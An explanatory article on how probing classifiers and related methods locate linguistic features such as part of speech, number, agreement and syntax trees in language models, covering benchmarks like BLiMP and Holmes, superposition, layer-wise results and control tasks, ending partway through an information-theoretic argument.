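# Which linguistic features language models represent, and how probing locates them

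## What counts as a linguistic feature inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that estimates how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. Training adjusts its parameters until those estimates fit a very large body of text. Nobody labels the nouns in that text or marks which verb belongs to which subject, yet the network's internal states come to carry information about both. Researchers have several methods for finding where this information is, what form it takes and whether the network uses it to predict words.

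*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists Jeffrey Elman's work among the early examples of this practice. In 1991, Elman followed the internal states of a small recurrent network word by word through a sentence. Probing, in which a small classifier is trained to predict a linguistic label from a model's internal states, flourished between 2016 and 2019. *Holmes* (Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues) counts at least 274 studies up to August 2023. Together they covered 289 tasks and 161 models, but even the most common task, labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, had been tried on only 23% of the models.

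### One sentence through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In "The keys to the cabinet are", for example, each word might be one token. The model looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in a table, and each layer then revises that vector. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, and each of its coordinates is a unit. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) counts units this way. The oldest model in the study, GPT-2 XL from 2019, has 48 layers and 1,600 coordinates per activation, so it has 76,800 units. Many authors call a unit a "neuron", but *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reserves that word for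 coordinates inside one component of the layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP).

Each layer makes two additions. If h stands for the activations of all the tokens, then, leaving out some rescaling steps, layer l computes:

h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attentionₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

Attention moves information between tokens, while the MLP transforms each token's activation separately. Both add their outputs to the existing activation, so the activation at any layer, called the residual stream, is the sum of the initial vector and the outputs of all earlier components.

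An attention component has several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes one vector from the current token and one from every token it may read. It converts how well the current token's vector matches each of the others into weights that sum to one, then adds a mixture of information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. In models that generate text from left to right, a mask prevents the heads from reading later tokens.

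The model predicts the verb of the example from the activation at "cabinet", the last token before it. "Cabinet" is singular, but the verb must agree with the plural "keys", three tokens earlier, so attention has to carry information about "keys" forward, either directly or through the tokens in between. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at "cabinet" into one score per vocabulary entry, and the scores into probabilities. If the transfer has worked, the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is".

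### The grammatical properties in question

A part of speech is a word's class, such as noun or verb. The same spelling can have different parts of speech in different contexts, as with "keys", which is a noun above and a verb in "she keys in the code". Number is the contrast between singular and plural. Subject-verb agreement links two words, since the verb's form has to match the number of its subject. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) contrasts "the cat leaps" with the ungrammatical "the cat leap".

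Word forms and linguistic features do not correspond one to one. The German article *der* accompanies masculine nouns in the nominative case but feminine nouns in the dative and genitive, so a network that represents only the token *der* does not yet represent gender or case. *Understanding or Memorizing?* (Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold, 2026) uses this ambiguity in its experiments.

Forming a question depends on the structure of the whole sentence. To turn "The dog that is barking can swim" into a yes/no question, English moves the main clause's auxiliary to the front, giving "Can the dog that is barking swim?" A simpler rule, "move the first auxiliary", would give the ungrammatical "Is the dog that barking can swim?" Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, reviewed models trained on at most 100 million words, roughly the amount a child encounters,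 and found that they tend towards surface rules like this one. Questions with "what" or "which" can also move a phrase away from its usual position. In "what did the waiter find", "what" comes first, but a reader understands it as the object of "find". Linguists call the displaced phrase a filler, the empty position a gap, and the link between them a filler-gap dependency.

### Minimal pairs and surprisal

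To test whether a model respects a rule, researchers usually compare two sentences that differ only in whether they obey it. The measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a sentence. It adds up over the words:

surprisal(w₁ … wₙ) = −Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

The model passes a minimal pair if the grammatical sentence has the lower surprisal.

The best-known collection is the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, or *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019). It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each, grouped into 12 categories. *BLiMP* calls the sets "paradigms" and the categories "phenomena", but later papers often call the sets phenomena. A script generated the pairs by filling grammar templates with words from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items.

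| Category | Sets | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 6 | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. |
| Determiner-noun agreement | 8 | Rachelle had bought that chair. | Rachelle had bought that chairs. |
| Anaphor agreement | 2 | Many girls insulted themselves. | Many girls insulted herself. |
| Filler-gap | 7 | Brett knew what many waiters find. | The same sentence with "that" in place of "what" |

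Twenty people each judged five pairs from every set. Their majority vote matched the intended answer 96.4% of the time, and their individual votes matched it 88.6% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-2, the best model of 2019, reached 81.5%. Drechsel and colleagues now describe near-perfect accuracy on many grammatical phenomena as normal.

Why compare pairs, when one could simply call improbable sentences ungrammatical? Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, answer with a small model of how text arises. A writer has a message m and expresses it either grammatically (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0), so that the probability of a string s is

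P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m), summed over all m and g.

A grammatical sentence can have a low probability because its message is unlikely. GPT-2 gives the grammatical "The moons emerge" a higher surprisal than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. In a well-made pair, the two sentences have nearly the same message, so the remaining difference in probability reflects grammar. Tests on 280,000 English and Chinese pairs supported this, and also confirmed that probability separates grammatical and ungrammatical strings poorly when they aren't paired. According to Hu and colleagues' analysis, even a model with flawless grammar would show the same overlap, so the poor separation doesn't show that models lack a notion of grammaticality. Critics had inferred that it did, since people can judge a sentence without comparing it to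 another.

*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that BLiMP's templates often produce sentences with little structural diversity and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues had anticipated the objection about meaning, arguing that both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, so the effect cancels out. The lack of structural diversity is harder to dismiss, because a model may get a thousand sentences with the same structure right by relying on one shallow regularity. Extending the method to other languages can also introduce errors. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) notes that Arabic verbs do not inflect for plural when they precede their subject, so a pair that required a plural verb there would mark a correct model wrong.

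Even a perfect score does not show how the model chose the verb. A model could produce "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" by finding the subject and matching its number, by matching the first noun, or by recalling that "are" often comes soon after "keys". Better test sentences rule out some of these explanations. *Collocational bootstrapping* (2026) places one prepositional phrase before the subject and another after it, as in "Near the windows the key to the cabinets is", so that matching either the first noun or the noun nearest the verb gives the wrong answer. Some of its test sets also use subject-verb pairs that never occurred in training, which makes memory a less likely explanation.

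Drechsel and colleagues calculated how a model's weights would have to change to favour a different article in German sentences where the article was hidden. From this they learned one direction of change for each swap of gender or case. Applying a change learned for one combination of gender and case often altered the articles in unrelated combinations, and the weights most affected by different changes overlapped heavily. They conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations. The effect on unrelated combinations is the stronger evidence for this. The overlap alone would be weak evidence, because a shared rule could also use shared weights.

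### Decodable, simply encoded, used

The statement that a model "represents" plural number can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that grammatical number is decodable, meaning that some procedure can recover it from the activations. This is easy to satisfy because the activations are computed from the text, which already determines the number. A sufficiently powerful decoder could do the grammatical analysis itself.

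A stronger claim, which Barez and colleagues call the linear representation hypothesis, is that a concept corresponds to a direction φ in the space of activations. On this view, the product φ·h measures how strongly the concept is present in the activation h, and adding a multiple of φ to h shifts the model's behaviour accordingly. A feature can be decodable without being encoded this way. Suppose a model had only two units and produced (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for plural nouns and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for singular ones. Checking whether the signs match would identify grammatical number without error, but no single direction would separate the two groups. Barez and colleagues consider the hypothesis a useful approximation for some concepts, with well-documented exceptions.

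The third claim is that the model uses the property, meaning that changing the encoding changes the output in the expected way. For example, if someone alters whatever marks "keys" as plural and the model then favours "is" over "are", the encoding affects the prediction. A model can use a property without encoding it in a simple form. Even when the encoding has a simple form, such as a direction that tracks number accurately, later layers may not use it.

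Researchers use the word "feature" in different senses. Barez and colleagues require a feature both to predict a concept and to affect the behaviour associated with it. Researchers who use probes often apply the word to any property they can detect in the activations.

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found that a probe's success at recovering sentence structure often doesn't predict the same model's results on BLiMP. If the recovered structure guided the model's choices, probes should do better on the pairs that the model gets right. Only 8 of the 67 sets showed this reliably in at least five models. A score for the whole sentence could dilute the one link that matters, such as the link between subject and verb, so the paper also compared results for that link alone in four difficult agreement and filler-gap sets. In three of them, the probe's success coincided with the model's only 40 to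 60% of the time for most models.

### More features than units

There is little reason to expect a single unit in the residual stream to represent a feature. As Barez and colleagues explain, no operation singles out the residual stream's coordinates, so one could rotate the axes, adjust the weights to match and obtain the same computation. There is more reason to expect individual units to represent features inside the MLP, where a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. Even so, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes an MLP unit in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Units that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic.

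One proposed cause is superposition, the encoding of more features than the space has dimensions. Three features can share two units if their directions lie 120 degrees apart:

φ₁ = (1, 0), φ₂ = (−½, √3/2), φ₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The dot product of any two of these directions is −½. When only the first feature is active, reading the activation along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½, and setting negative values to zero recovers the original feature values exactly. When the first two are active together, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, which identifies the correct pair but at half strength. When all three are active, the vectors cancel and every reading is zero. The scheme therefore works only when few features are active at once. It also makes the units hard to interpret, since the first unit responds to all three features and the second to two of them.

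A space with thousands of dimensions can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones, and nearly perpendicular directions interfere only slightly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) infers that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need directions with less interference. If so, grammatical number, which English marks on most nouns, should be easier to isolate than a rarely used construction.

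Superposition remains a hypothesis about large models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which developed it in small artificial networks, expected superposition to occur in real ones too but was much less sure about its geometry. Polysemanticity does not prove superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a network with one on-off unit and four equally common features, each of which indicates a different next token. The average surprisal is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.82) if the unit fires for only one feature, and ln 2 (about 0.69) if it fires for two. Training would therefore favour a unit that fires for two features, even though superposition is impossible with a single on-off unit. Sparse autoencoders re-express activations as a few active entries from a much longer list, to try to recover separate features whatever the cause of polysemanticity.

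### Three senses of "specific"

Researchers use "specific" in at least three ways, and whether a model's features are mostly specific or mostly general depends on which meaning they use.

Features differ in how many tokens they respond to. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) measures this with entropy, H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ, where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. Entropy is zero for a feature that responds to only one token and log n for a feature that responds equally to n tokens.

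A feature can also be specific in the sense that it serves one grammatical rule. Kryvosheieva and colleagues list, for each BLiMP set, the 1% of units whose activations differ most in size between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and compare the lists. A unit that appears on only one list is specific in this sense, regardless of which words activate it. They find that different kinds of agreement share many units.

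Finally, a feature can be specific because it is active on little text. Heap and colleagues mention the concept "serendipitous", which appears only rarely.

Some hypothetical features would count as linguistic in one sense but not in another. One of them tracks parasitic gaps, in which one filler belongs to two gaps, as in "Which article did you file without reading?"

| Imaginary feature | Tokens | Grammatical rules | Share of text |
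|---|---|---|---|
| The word "the" | one | none in particular | large |
| The word "themselves" | one | one (anaphor agreement) | small |
| Parasitic gap | many | one | tiny |
| Plural number | many | several kinds of agreement | large |

The feature for "the" is as specific as possible by tokens but very general by share of text, while the one for parasitic gaps is general by tokens and specific in the other two senses. The number of features classed as specific or general can therefore differ between senses. Even within one sense, it can change with how finely someone divides the grammar. BLiMP has eight sets for determiner-noun agreement, and some differ only in whether the noun or the determiner changes between the two sentences in each pair. A unit that appears on all eight lists is general if one counts sets but specific if one counts rules.

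## How a probing classifier is trained and read

In a probing study, researchers freeze the parameters of a language model f and train a probe g to predict a linguistic label z from fₗ(x), the model's activation at layer l for a text x. Training therefore changes only the probe and cannot add grammatical information to the activations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, dates what may be the first such studies to 2015, when researchers trained classifiers on static word embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every context.

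### From labelled text to a score

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) used a typical procedure on 25 models and six languages. It probed for a word's inflection (its grammatical form, such as plural or past tense) and its lexeme (the dictionary word that "walk" and "walked" share). The labels came from Universal Dependencies, a collection of texts annotated for grammar. In the English part, about half of the labelled words were nouns, and the rest were verbs and adjectives.

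The researchers ran each sentence through the frozen model and recorded the target word's activation in the residual stream at every layer. If the tokeniser had split the word, they kept the last piece's activation. Other studies, such as *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), average the activations of all the pieces instead. The researchers then divided the labelled words into a training set, a validation set for choosing the probe's settings, and a test set. They trained a separate probe for each layer, which gave one test accuracy per layer.

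How to interpret a probe's score depends on whether the test words also appear in the training set. If "dogs" appears in both, the probe can label it correctly just because its test vectors are close to training vectors labeled "plural". Keeping the test words out of training entirely is a stricter test, because the probe must then rely on something that the vectors of different plural nouns have in common. This test can't be used when the probe predicts lexemes, because a classifier cannot predict "walk" if no form of "walk" was in its training data.

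The position of the recorded token also matters, because in a left-to-right model an activation cannot depend on later words. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences at three positions: just before the critical words, at those words, and at the end of the sentence. The probes succeeded at the last two positions but not the first, where the error has not yet appeared.

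### The logistic probe

For a property with two values, the usual probe is logistic regression:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Here h is the activation, w contains one weight per unit, b shifts the threshold, and p is the estimated probability that the word is, say, plural. Training looks for the w and b that minimise

L = −(1/m) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

over m training words, with yᵢ = 1 for plural and 0 for singular. This loss is the average surprisal of the correct label.

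Suppose that activations have two units and that training has reached w = (2, −1) and b = 0.

| Word | Activation h | w·h + b | p (plural) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | (1.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| dog | (−0.5, 1) | −2 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the probe labels both words correctly. Each word contributes (p − y)h to the gradient, so the next training step would move w in the direction (0.17, −0.08), which is almost the direction w already points. The step would therefore make the probabilities more extreme but hardly move the boundary between singular and plural. Whenever a straight boundary separates the training words perfectly, the loss can keep falling for ever as the weights grow, which is one reason researchers penalise large weights.

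The probe's weight vector w gives a direction in activation space along which the two classes differ, so a successful linear probe is evidence that the model encodes the property in a simple form. The individual weights are harder to interpret. A unit can receive a large weight because it carries information about grammatical number or because it helps cancel noise in another unit.

For properties with many values, the probe needs one weight vector per label. Li and Subramani used ridge regression, which has an exact solution:

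W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

Each row of X is a training activation, and the matching row of Y has a 1 under the correct label and 0 elsewhere. The term λI, with λ = 0.01, penalises large weights. For a new activation h, the probe computes hW and picks the label with the highest score.

### Multilayer probes and probes on a few units

A linear probe fails on the earlier example of a two-unit code in which matching signs, (1, 1) or (−1, −1), mean plural and opposite signs mean singular. At best it gets three of the four activations right. A multilayer probe with two hidden units solves the task:

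r₁ = max(0, h₁ + h₂), r₂ = max(0, −h₁ − h₂)

The sum r₁ + r₂ is 2 for both plural activations and 0 for both singular ones. Li and Subramani's multilayer probes had 64 hidden units.

Belinkov describes a disagreement over how complex a probe should be. Many researchers prefer simple probes, but Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain. The two sides are partly answering different questions, since a complex probe tests whether a property can be decoded at all, while a linear probe tests whether it is encoded simply. In Li and Subramani's study, the choice of probe made little difference to accuracy for inflection. For lexemes, the multilayer probes were slightly more accurate at most depths, though a control with random labels suggested that part of this advantage came from memorisation.

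A probe can also be more restricted than a linear one. Dimension selection, which Waldis and colleagues trace to 2020 work by Lucas Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, aims to find a small set of units that is enough for the task. A simple version starts with the most informative unit, then repeatedly adds whichever unit improves the probe most. In the example with "dog" and "dogs", the first unit alone separates the words, with values of 1.5 and −0.5. The method measures how concentrated the information is in units, not how simple the encoding is. A feature captured by a single direction would still look widely spread if that direction drew about equally on a thousand units.

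### The structural probe

Parts of speech and number belong to single words, but syntax also connects words. A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on. In "The keys to the cabinet vanished", "vanished" is linked directly to its subject, "keys". "Cabinet" is next to "vanished" in the sentence but two links away in the tree, because it depends on "keys".

John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced a probe for such trees in 2019. It multiplies every activation by the same matrix B and measures how far apart the results are. *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More* (2024) gives the distance and the training objective as

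d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ) = ‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖

minimise over B: Σ (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ | d_T(i, j) − d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² |

where d_T(i, j) is the number of links between words i and j in the annotated tree, n is the number of words in the sentence, and the outer sum runs over sentences.

Without the square in the objective, many trees would not fit. For example, if a word has three dependents, each dependent is one link from the word and two links from each of the others. With ordinary distances, two dependents can be 2 apart only if they lie on exactly opposite sides of the word, and three points cannot all be opposite one another. With squared distances, the word can sit at the origin and its dependents at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each dependent then has a squared distance of 1 from the word and 2 from the other dependents. Similarly, giving each link its own perpendicular axis reproduces any tree exactly.

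Researchers turn the predicted distances into a tree by computing the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. Prim's algorithm starts from one word and repeatedly adds the shortest link to a word that is still unconnected. If the predicted squared distances among "keys", "cabinet" and "vanished" are close to the true values of 1, 1 and 2, the algorithm links "keys" to both other words but leaves "cabinet" and "vanished" unlinked, even though they are adjacent in the sentence. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) proves that each set of tree distances corresponds to exactly one undirected tree, so the distances are enough to recover it.

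The usual score, the undirected unlabelled attachment score, is the share of annotated links that the predicted tree contains. It ignores which word depends on which and what kind of link joins them. Hewitt and Manning used a second probe for direction, in which the squared length of a word's transformed vector represents the word's depth in the tree, as *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) explains. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) extends the method to the type and direction of links. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) keeps the original probe, with 64 output dimensions and a separate B for each point in the residual stream, but scores each type of link separately, since a good overall score can hide failures on particular relations.

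### The order of layers in ELMo and BERT

Early probing studies compared layers to see whether networks analyse text in stages. Matthew Peters and colleagues found that the lower layers of ELMo, their 2018 recurrent language model, held more local syntax, while the higher layers held more about meaning. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) extended the comparison to BERT, a transformer that reads in both directions and learns by filling in hidden words. The results followed the order of steps in older language-processing software: parts of speech, then sentence structure, names, semantic roles (who did what to whom), and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

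One of the study's measures was the "expected layer". For each depth l, the researchers trained a probe with access to all layers up to l. If Δₗ is the improvement in score when layer l joins the others, then

expected layer = Σ l·Δₗ / Σ Δₗ

Suppose the score is 60 with only the initial vectors, 80 after adding layer 1, 90 after adding layer 2 and still 90 after layer 3. The expected layer is (1·20 + 2·10 + 3·0) / 30, or about 1.3. This measures where the score rises, not whether a probe on layer 3 alone would still succeed. Parts of speech can therefore have a low expected layer and still be decodable at every depth. The order also held only on average. In some sentences, BERT determined a word's lower-level label only after information about the wider meaning was available.

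### Layer by layer in newer models

Li and Subramani's probes show how much the expected layer can leave out. These are accuracies of their linear probes on English, in percent, at five relative depths:

| Model | Property | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | Inflection | 93.4 | 97.1 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 95.1 |
| BERT-Base | Lexeme | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
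| Llama-3-8B | Inflection | 91.2 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 97.6 | 96.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | Lexeme | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Inflection | 91.5 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 97.3 | 95.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Lexeme | 91.6 | 95.2 | 76.9 | 80.8 | 78.1 |

Probes can decode inflection throughout the network. Their scores start high, as expected, because the form "dogs" already shows that the noun is plural. The rise over the first quarter of the network probably comes from context, which is needed to tell whether "keys" is a noun or a verb.

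Lexemes become harder to decode with depth, most of all in Turkish, where average accuracy fell from about 95% to 25%. Li and Subramani suggest that models keep grammatical features because these constrain which word forms can appear, but represent less of the current word's identity as they incorporate its context. They also note that lexemes far outnumber inflectional categories, and that rare lexemes cause most of the errors. This could explain why lexeme scores are lower overall, but it probably doesn't explain why they fall with depth, because the labels are the same at every layer.

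In the newer models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the decline partly reverses at 75% of their depth and then resumes. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for token identity, which is easy to decode in the earliest layers, becomes harder to decode, then somewhat easier, and then harder again near the end.

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles, 56 of which reported where in the model probes for syntax did best, most often in the middle layers. These studies usually described syntax as stronger in those layers rather than absent from the others, and the reviewers conclude that representations change gradually and in overlapping stages. The evidence comes largely from old models, with BERT and its variants supplying 58% of all the results in the review.

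In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) tested a much larger model, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, without training classifiers. They paired sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but different meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They then checked whether sentences that were close neighbours in one set had partners that were close neighbours in the other. They scored this similarity from 0 (no relation) to 1 (nearest neighbours coincide). For syntactic pairs, it stayed above 0.7 in every layer when they kept the activations of the last six tokens in order. For paraphrases, it was low in the early layers and high in the central ones.

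Acevedo and colleagues regard this as partial confirmation of the pipeline, because meaning emerges after syntax but syntax remains represented alongside it. The early result for syntax is weaker evidence than it looks. Most words reveal their part of speech without context, so two sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech could resemble each other before the model has analysed any structure.

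DeepSeek-V3 and the newest models in Li and Subramani's study date from late 2024. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) adds Apertus, an open model from 2025. The paper measures how many dimensions the activations occupy around each token and tests which linguistic properties predict that number. Surface properties mattered most in early layers, while properties of nouns and sentence structure became more important in middle and later layers. This is roughly the order found in BERT, though the measure is different and the order here is the one in which properties become prominent.

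### Holmes: many properties, one layer

Earlier studies had covered tasks and models unevenly, so Waldis and colleagues built the Holmes benchmark to apply one procedure to 59 models. It has 208 English datasets on 66 phenomena. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) counts 75 datasets on syntax, 67 on semantics, 28 on discourse, 19 on morphology (the forms of words) and 19 on reasoning, which includes negation. For each dataset, Holmes trains a linear probe on the last layer, usually with 70% of the examples for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, and repeats this with five random seeds. Scores varied little between seeds, with an average standard deviation of 0.02.

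Probes did better on morphology and syntax than on the other three areas. Within the Pythia and T5 model families, larger models generally did better, and scores for morphology and syntax jumped once models passed roughly half a billion parameters for Pythia and one billion for T5. Training models to follow instructions raised their average winning rate (the share of comparisons with other models that they win) by 10% for morphology and 5% for syntax, but lowered it slightly for semantics and discourse. The change for morphology ranged across models from −8% for the smallest Llama-2 to +41% for UL2.

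Among models with up to 220 million parameters, encoders such as BERT, which read in both directions, had an average winning rate of 52%, compared with 21% for decoders, which read from left to right. Even Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters did not match BERT on the parts of speech of very common words such as "the". Waldis and colleagues attribute this to decoders not seeing the words that follow, which leaves them no context from which to build a stable representation of "the" at the start of a sentence.

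The choice of layer may also contribute to decoders' lower grammar scores in Holmes. A decoder's last layer prepares the prediction of the next word, so the current word's grammar may not be easy to read there. In Li and Subramani's inflection scores, BERT-Base leads the similarly sized GPT-2 Small by 95.1% to 90.9% at the last layer, but only by 97.7% to 97.1% halfway through the network. This comparison covers only one property and one pair of models, but it suggests that Holmes overstates how much less grammar decoders encode.

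Running the full benchmark takes a lot of computation, so Waldis and colleagues also made FlashHolmes, which drops examples that hardly affect the ranking and needs about 3% as much.

### Probing across training checkpoints

Developers sometimes save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Researchers can train a new probe on each checkpoint to trace when a property becomes decodable. *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) did this for nine tasks on five versions of BERT, each trained for two million steps from different random starting weights. Scores on many tasks had already levelled off by the earliest published checkpoint, at 20,000 steps, so the researchers retrained the models and saved 29 additional checkpoints from the early phase.

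Most of the improvement came between steps 1,000 and 10,000. The score for parts of speech had passed 90% of its final value by step 10,000, which is 0.5% of training. Dependency links and coreference kept improving until about step 100,000, and name recognition continued to improve after that. Among the parts of speech, nouns kept improving after the other classes had stabilised, probably because new nouns keep turning up in text, whereas all the determiners and pronouns soon appear.

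The same study measured when BERT's pipeline, the ordering of tasks by layer, forms during training. Each probe read a weighted mixture of all layers, with learned weights αₗ, and the sum Σ l·αₗ gave the average depth of the information it used. Early in training, the useful information for all nine tasks lay in the lower half of the network. It then moved upwards, and the tasks gradually separated into different depths until about step 500,000. The scores for syntax had stopped rising long before the pipeline settled.

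The encoding can keep changing after the probe's score levels off. Besides the score, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues measured how many bits it takes to describe the probe together with the labels it fails to predict. For parts of speech, this number kept falling after the score had levelled off, so the information was becoming easier to extract.

Li and Subramani probed checkpoints of two larger decoders, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Accuracy for inflection was high from the first checkpoint, while accuracy for lexemes peaked early and then declined. But the first Pythia checkpoint comes after a single update to random weights (step 1), so the model cannot have learned English inflection by then. The probe can still score well because the model's random starting vectors differ from token to token, and it can learn which of them belong to plural nouns. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found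 the same effect in BERT, where probes for parts of speech scored above 60% before any training, so they used the untrained model as the baseline for measuring what training had added.

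## Why a high probe score can mislead, and the controls for it

Probes score above chance even on untrained networks, because they can memorise the labels of individual words. They can do the same on a trained model, and accuracy alone does not show whether they have.

### Memorised words and control tasks

To measure how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built control tasks. A control task keeps the words and the set of labels but gives every distinct word a random label. With 45 part-of-speech tags, "cat" might become a preposition and "ran" a determiner, in every sentence where they occur. One word's label reveals nothing about another's, so the probe can only identify the word and recall its label. The measure of interest is the difference between the two scores:

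selectivity = accuracy on the linguistic task − accuracy on the control task

They applied this to ELMo's two contextual layers, using a linear probe and a multilayer probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. The figures are percentages, with selectivity in percentage points.

| ELMo layer | Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
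| 1 | Multilayer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| 2 | Multilayer | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

On layer 1 of ELMo, the multilayer probe is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on real tags and 21.6 points more accurate on random tags. The multilayer probe's high accuracy on real tags is therefore weak evidence about what ELMo represents, because the probe can learn to label most words correctly even when the tags are random.

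Layer 1 has higher accuracy than layer 2 but lower selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in layer 1, which is closer to the initial word vectors, and that the probe uses their identity to guess the tag. Li and Subramani found that selectivity also rose with depth in Qwen2.5-7B on Chinese text, from 4.7 points at the bottom of the network to 40.8 at the top for linear probes of inflection. For lexemes, selectivity was about zero at every depth. This would be expected even if the activations identified lexemes perfectly, because a lexeme label applies to only a few word forms and a probe has to learn it word by word, just like a random label.

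Researchers can make a probe more selective by restricting it. When Hewitt and Liang cut the probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, selectivity on the language model's layer 1 rose from 4.5 to 16.6 points, while accuracy on real tags fell by only 0.1 points. Training the probe on fewer sentences also improved selectivity for parts of speech. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to restrict probes, did not help.

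Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label. The ideal solution to a control task is therefore a lookup table that returns each word's label from training and guesses the most common label for new words. If a share u of the test words is new and the guess is wrong for a share e of those, the table's accuracy is 1 − u·e, or about 97.5% when u = 3% and e = 85%. Choosing probes for their selectivity therefore means choosing probes that memorise badly, although memorising words is part of knowing a language.

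*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task must come from the probe alone. It trains a prompt to make the model itself produce the tag. In the paper's other tests, this method was the most selective of those compared, but it scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones.

This second objection is more serious for comparisons between layers. To solve a control task, a probe must recover the word from the activation, so the control score depends on the activation as well as on the probe. A layer can therefore have higher selectivity just because words are harder to identify from its activations. The linear probe's accuracy on real tags was slightly lower for ELMo's second layer than for its first, so the second layer's higher selectivity came entirely from its lower control score.

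An alternative to control tasks is to keep the test words out of the training set. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that this makes control tasks unnecessary if the probe is also a single linear layer. But the method suits nouns and verbs better than determiners or pronouns, because English has so few determiners and pronouns that holding some out leaves little to train on.

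### The information argument

Control tasks assume that a probe can either read a property from the activations or learn the task by itself. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy. Let T be the label, S the sentence and R the model's activations for it. Before seeing anything, an observer's uncertainty about the label, in bits, is the entropy

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

The mutual information I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R) is the amount by which the activations reduce that uncertainty. Processing data can discard information but never add any, and the model computes R from S, so

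I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R)

Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same activations, so one could in principle work back from R to S. The same rule then applies in the other direction:

I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S)

The two quantities must be equal. The activations contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does, whether or not the model has learned any grammar. (For a single activation in a left-to-right model, "the sentence" means the text up to that word.)

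The argument also explains why Pimentel and colleagues prefer the most accurate probe. If H_q(T | R) is the average surprisal, in bits, that a probe q assigns to the correct labels, then

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

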